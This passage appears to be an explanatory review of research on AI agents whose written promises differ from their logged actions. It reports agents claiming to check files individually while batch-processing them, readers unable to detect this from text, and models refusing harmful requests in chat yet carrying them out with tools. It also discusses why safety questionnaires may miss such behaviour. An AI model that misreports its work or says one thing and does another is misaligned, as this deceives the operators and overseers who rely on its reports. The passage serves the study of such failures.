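VCR is the share of sessions in which the agent says it will follow the procedure, and ACR is the share in which the log shows that it did. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed in all ten default sessions and complied in none.

The main experiment tested six models from 2024 and 2025 with four versions of the request. The table gives the percentage of files each model read individually.

| Model | Default request | "Do NOT batch read" | "Deadline tomorrow" | "As a senior auditor" |
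|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 31 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 93 | 70 | 60 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 48 | 62 |

The paper's main result is the column of zeros, which covers 60 sessions, but some of these may not be broken promises. Shin quotes the default request only as "check these files". If that was the whole request, an agent that processed the files together disobeyed no instruction. The models said they would follow the procedure in at least 90% of these sessions, which suggests that the instruction appeared somewhere. But then the results for the other requests are puzzling. Mentioning a deadline should encourage shortcuts, yet it raised Claude Sonnet 4's compliance rate from 0% to 100%. The other three requests may have stated the procedure more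 clearly than the default did.

GPT-4o's other zero is harder to excuse. That request explicitly ruled out batch reading, and GPT-4o still read none of the files individually.

Two further experiments show that the models could follow the procedure. A single correction during the session fixed the problem in all 30 default sessions where Shin tried it. Removing the batch tools raised the average compliance rate across three models from 0% to 74.7%, though Llama reached only 24%. An agent without those tools has no quick alternative, so this result is better evidence of ability than of willingness.

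Compliance also depended heavily on the task. The models recorded a reason for each decision in 97% of sessions that asked for it. They compared sources individually in 20%, and scanned for personal data and masked it before starting their analysis in only 4%. The masking task had no batch tool, so access to one can't explain that failure.

Shin's explanation is that training rewards detailed, helpful text, which includes written reasons but not the order in which an agent handles data. This is plausible, but Shin did not measure what any of the models' training rewarded, and infers the rewards partly from the behaviour they are supposed to explain. A shared cause also does not easily explain why the models differ. When told to report on each file before opening the next, Claude Sonnet 4 complied in every session and Llama in none.

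### Does rewarding text make broken promises inevitable?

Shin also offers a mathematical argument. Let y be the text an agent writes and b its behaviour. The argument assumes that the training reward R(y) depends only on the text, that the user's benefit U(b) depends only on the behaviour, and that the same text can accompany different behaviour.

Suppose two loan agents both write, "I checked each file individually." One did, but the other summarised all the files in one call. The first agent is worth more to the bank, but both get the same reward R because their text is identical. Training on R therefore doesn't favour the honest agent. The argument works up to this point, and it shows that rewarding text alone doesn't constrain what agents do.

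Shin goes further and concludes that a gap between promise and action is inevitable. This requires a reason why training would favour the second agent over the first. In the last step of the proof, Shin supplies one by assuming that agents take whichever route takes the least effort, but this isn't among the paper's listed assumptions. Without it, the mathematics also allows for an agent that keeps every promise, since such an agent would earn just as much reward. It might have learned to do so from human writing, in which people often do what they have just said they will do.

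The paper concedes that equal rewards do not determine which behaviour a model adopts. It adds two other causes: developers train models to put the operator's standing instructions above the user's, and a quick tool is often available. Shin's data give the first cause limited support. The position of the procedure explained only about 9% of the variation in compliance, compared with 36% for the wording of the request. If low priority were the main problem, moving the procedure to a more authoritative position should have helped much more.

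Developers can also reward what a model does with tools, and Shin accepts that the theorem does not cover these rewards.

Many rewards fall between these cases because they score the result without checking the procedure. Suppose training rewards an agent for finding errors planted in the files. The reward favours reading each file over batch processing only if batch processing misses some of the errors. Otherwise, the reward again does not constrain which method the agent uses. A narrower version of Shin's argument therefore still applies to some agents trained with tools. A reward for the result gives no support to procedures that leave that result unchanged, such as masking personal data before an analysis.

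The argument may also help explain why broken promises were much rarer in Kang and colleagues' experiment. Their agents expressed each decision in text, so even a reward for text alone could have shaped the decision directly. However, the two experiments used different models and tasks, and either difference alone could explain the contrast.

### Reading the agent's account afterwards

A second theorem in Shin's paper states that no reader, however skilled, can detect the compliance gap from text alone. The proof defines the gap as the part of the behaviour that the text does not predict, then assumes that this part is independent of the text. The conclusion follows almost immediately, but it doesn't establish how much of an agent's behaviour cannot be predicted from the text.

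In a more informative experiment, nine people read agents' text from 29 pairs of sessions, without the logs, and judged whether each agent had complied fully, partly or only in words. In 15 cases the agent had complied, and the majority verdict was wrong in all 15. Random guessing among three answers would do that badly only about 0.2% of the time, so either the text or the readers' own suspicions misled them. Language models judging the same items were right 40% to 53% of the time, somewhat better than the 33% expected from guessing. The text therefore contained some evidence of what the agents had done, but the logs were a far better source.

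The bank could also ask the agent directly whether it broke a rule. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) found that reports made after a violation vary widely by model. An honest report from one model is little reason to trust another model's report, so a bank that replaces the model behind its loan agent should test the agent's reports again. The test must include sessions in which the log shows a violation, because an agent that follows the rules in 95% of sessions and always reports that it followed them will be 95% accurate without ever revealing a violation.

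### What a safety questionnaire assumes

Developers and researchers often assess models with questions much like the bank's. A typical questionnaire describes a situation and asks the model what it would do or which action is right. In one example that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young discuss, the model is a babysitter who can either keep a child safe or expose the child to something potentially lethal, so the acceptable answer is obvious.

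Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that using such answers to judge an agent's safety requires two assumptions. The first, which they call scaffold-generalization, is that a model's answers match its behaviour once it has a scaffold, the software that connects it to tools, memory and incoming information. The second, situation-generalization, is that behaviour in the situations tested carries over to the many others that matter in use.

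Their main target is the first assumption. They expect it to fail because agents differ from models answering questions in four ways:

- An agent has to find the important facts in a stream of messages and files, whereas a questionnaire states them.
- An agent composes its own actions, whereas a questionnaire usually lists the options.
- An agent acts over many steps and responds to what happens, whereas a questionnaire usually takes one answer.
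- A scaffold often makes the model plan, reason and consult its memory before it acts.

The loan agent could cause harm through a series of steps that each seem harmless. It might copy a customer's records to a shared folder to save time, then send a colleague a link to that folder. A question about whether it would leak customer data describes neither step.

The second assumption is a problem even if the model's answers are honest. A short description fits a huge number of real situations, so the accurate answer would often be a probability. If an agent would leak data in one of every 10,000 situations that fit the description, "I would not" is correct for almost all of them, but the bank cares most about the exceptions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young contrast this with testing a car, where a few drives are informative because the car will behave much the same on other roads. An agent's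 behaviour is far more varied, so nobody can assume the same of it.

### Evidence that answers and actions differ

The paper cites some quite direct evidence. In one set of experiments, models usually refused harmful requests in chat but often carried them out when they had tools. In another, standard training on human feedback made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in tasks where it acted as an agent. *Mind the GAP* (2026), which Kang and colleagues cite, reports that safe text did not ensure safe tool calls in six frontier models, so an agent may say it refuses an action and still take it.

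These results mostly compare behaviour in chat with behaviour as an agent. Only some chat behaviour is an answer to a hypothetical question, so the results are indirect evidence about questionnaires. The paper also reports that a scaffold raised success on a number puzzle from about 7% to 74%. This is even weaker evidence, because the scaffold clearly changed what the model could do but may not have changed what it would choose to do.

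Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also consider why a model's answers might match its actions despite the differences. A description might put the model into the same internal state as the real situation would. They think this unlikely, because models can often recognise a test and small changes in wording alter their answers.

The other possibility is that the model correctly predicts what it would do. To do so, it needs accurate information about its own behaviour and must report it accurately. A model's original training text can't include its own behaviour, because people wrote the text before the model existed, and later training seldom rewards self-prediction. Even a model with this information might give the answer it predicts people will approve of. The nine forecasting tests support both doubts, since forecasts made from descriptions were nearly useless and mostly predicted better behaviour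 than the model showed.

### How a questionnaire could still be useful

The best reply is that a questionnaire doesn't have to resemble real situations. Personality questionnaires for people are also short and artificial, and psychologists accept one if its scores correlate with what people do. The four differences are reasons to expect a poor correlation, but only comparing the answers with agents' behaviour can show whether it is poor.

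Models' answers predict their behaviour in some cases. In Slama and colleagues' experiments, models' opinions of charities predicted their donation advice and refusals, but not their performance on longer tasks with tools, which are closest to what agents do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young acknowledge that models trained to write insecure code could describe that tendency without being trained to describe it. They also agree that the question is open and that a well-designed questionnaire may be valid for narrow risks in chat.

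For agents, they propose a test that would support the reply if a questionnaire passed it. Researchers would train models to have a dangerous tendency, confirm that it appears when the models act as agents, and check whether the questionnaire identifies those models. The bank could train one copy of its loan model to approve applications whenever a manager insists, then give the questionnaire to both the copy and the original. If both promise to follow the policy, the questionnaire has failed. If only the copy says it would give in, the questionnaire can detect at least this fault. It might still miss a fault that arose by accident or one the model learned to conceal.

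The result also depends on what researchers compare the answers with. Suppose models' self-reports on a trait agree well with ratings by language-model judges but hardly at all with ratings by people. Researchers who used only the language-model ratings would conclude that the self-reports are fairly accurate. But the judges may use the same criteria for the trait as the models do, in which case their agreement is weak evidence of how the models behave.

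Researchers don't have to choose between judges if they use records of what agents did. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026), cited by Kang and colleagues, analysed about 345,000 records of agents at work, covering 80 models. The models' self-reported traits correlated only weakly with the differences in their behaviour. This is evidence against using questionnaires about general traits to predict what agents will do. A question about one particular action, such as whether the loan agent would skip an identity check when a manager asks, might predict behaviour better, as it does with people.
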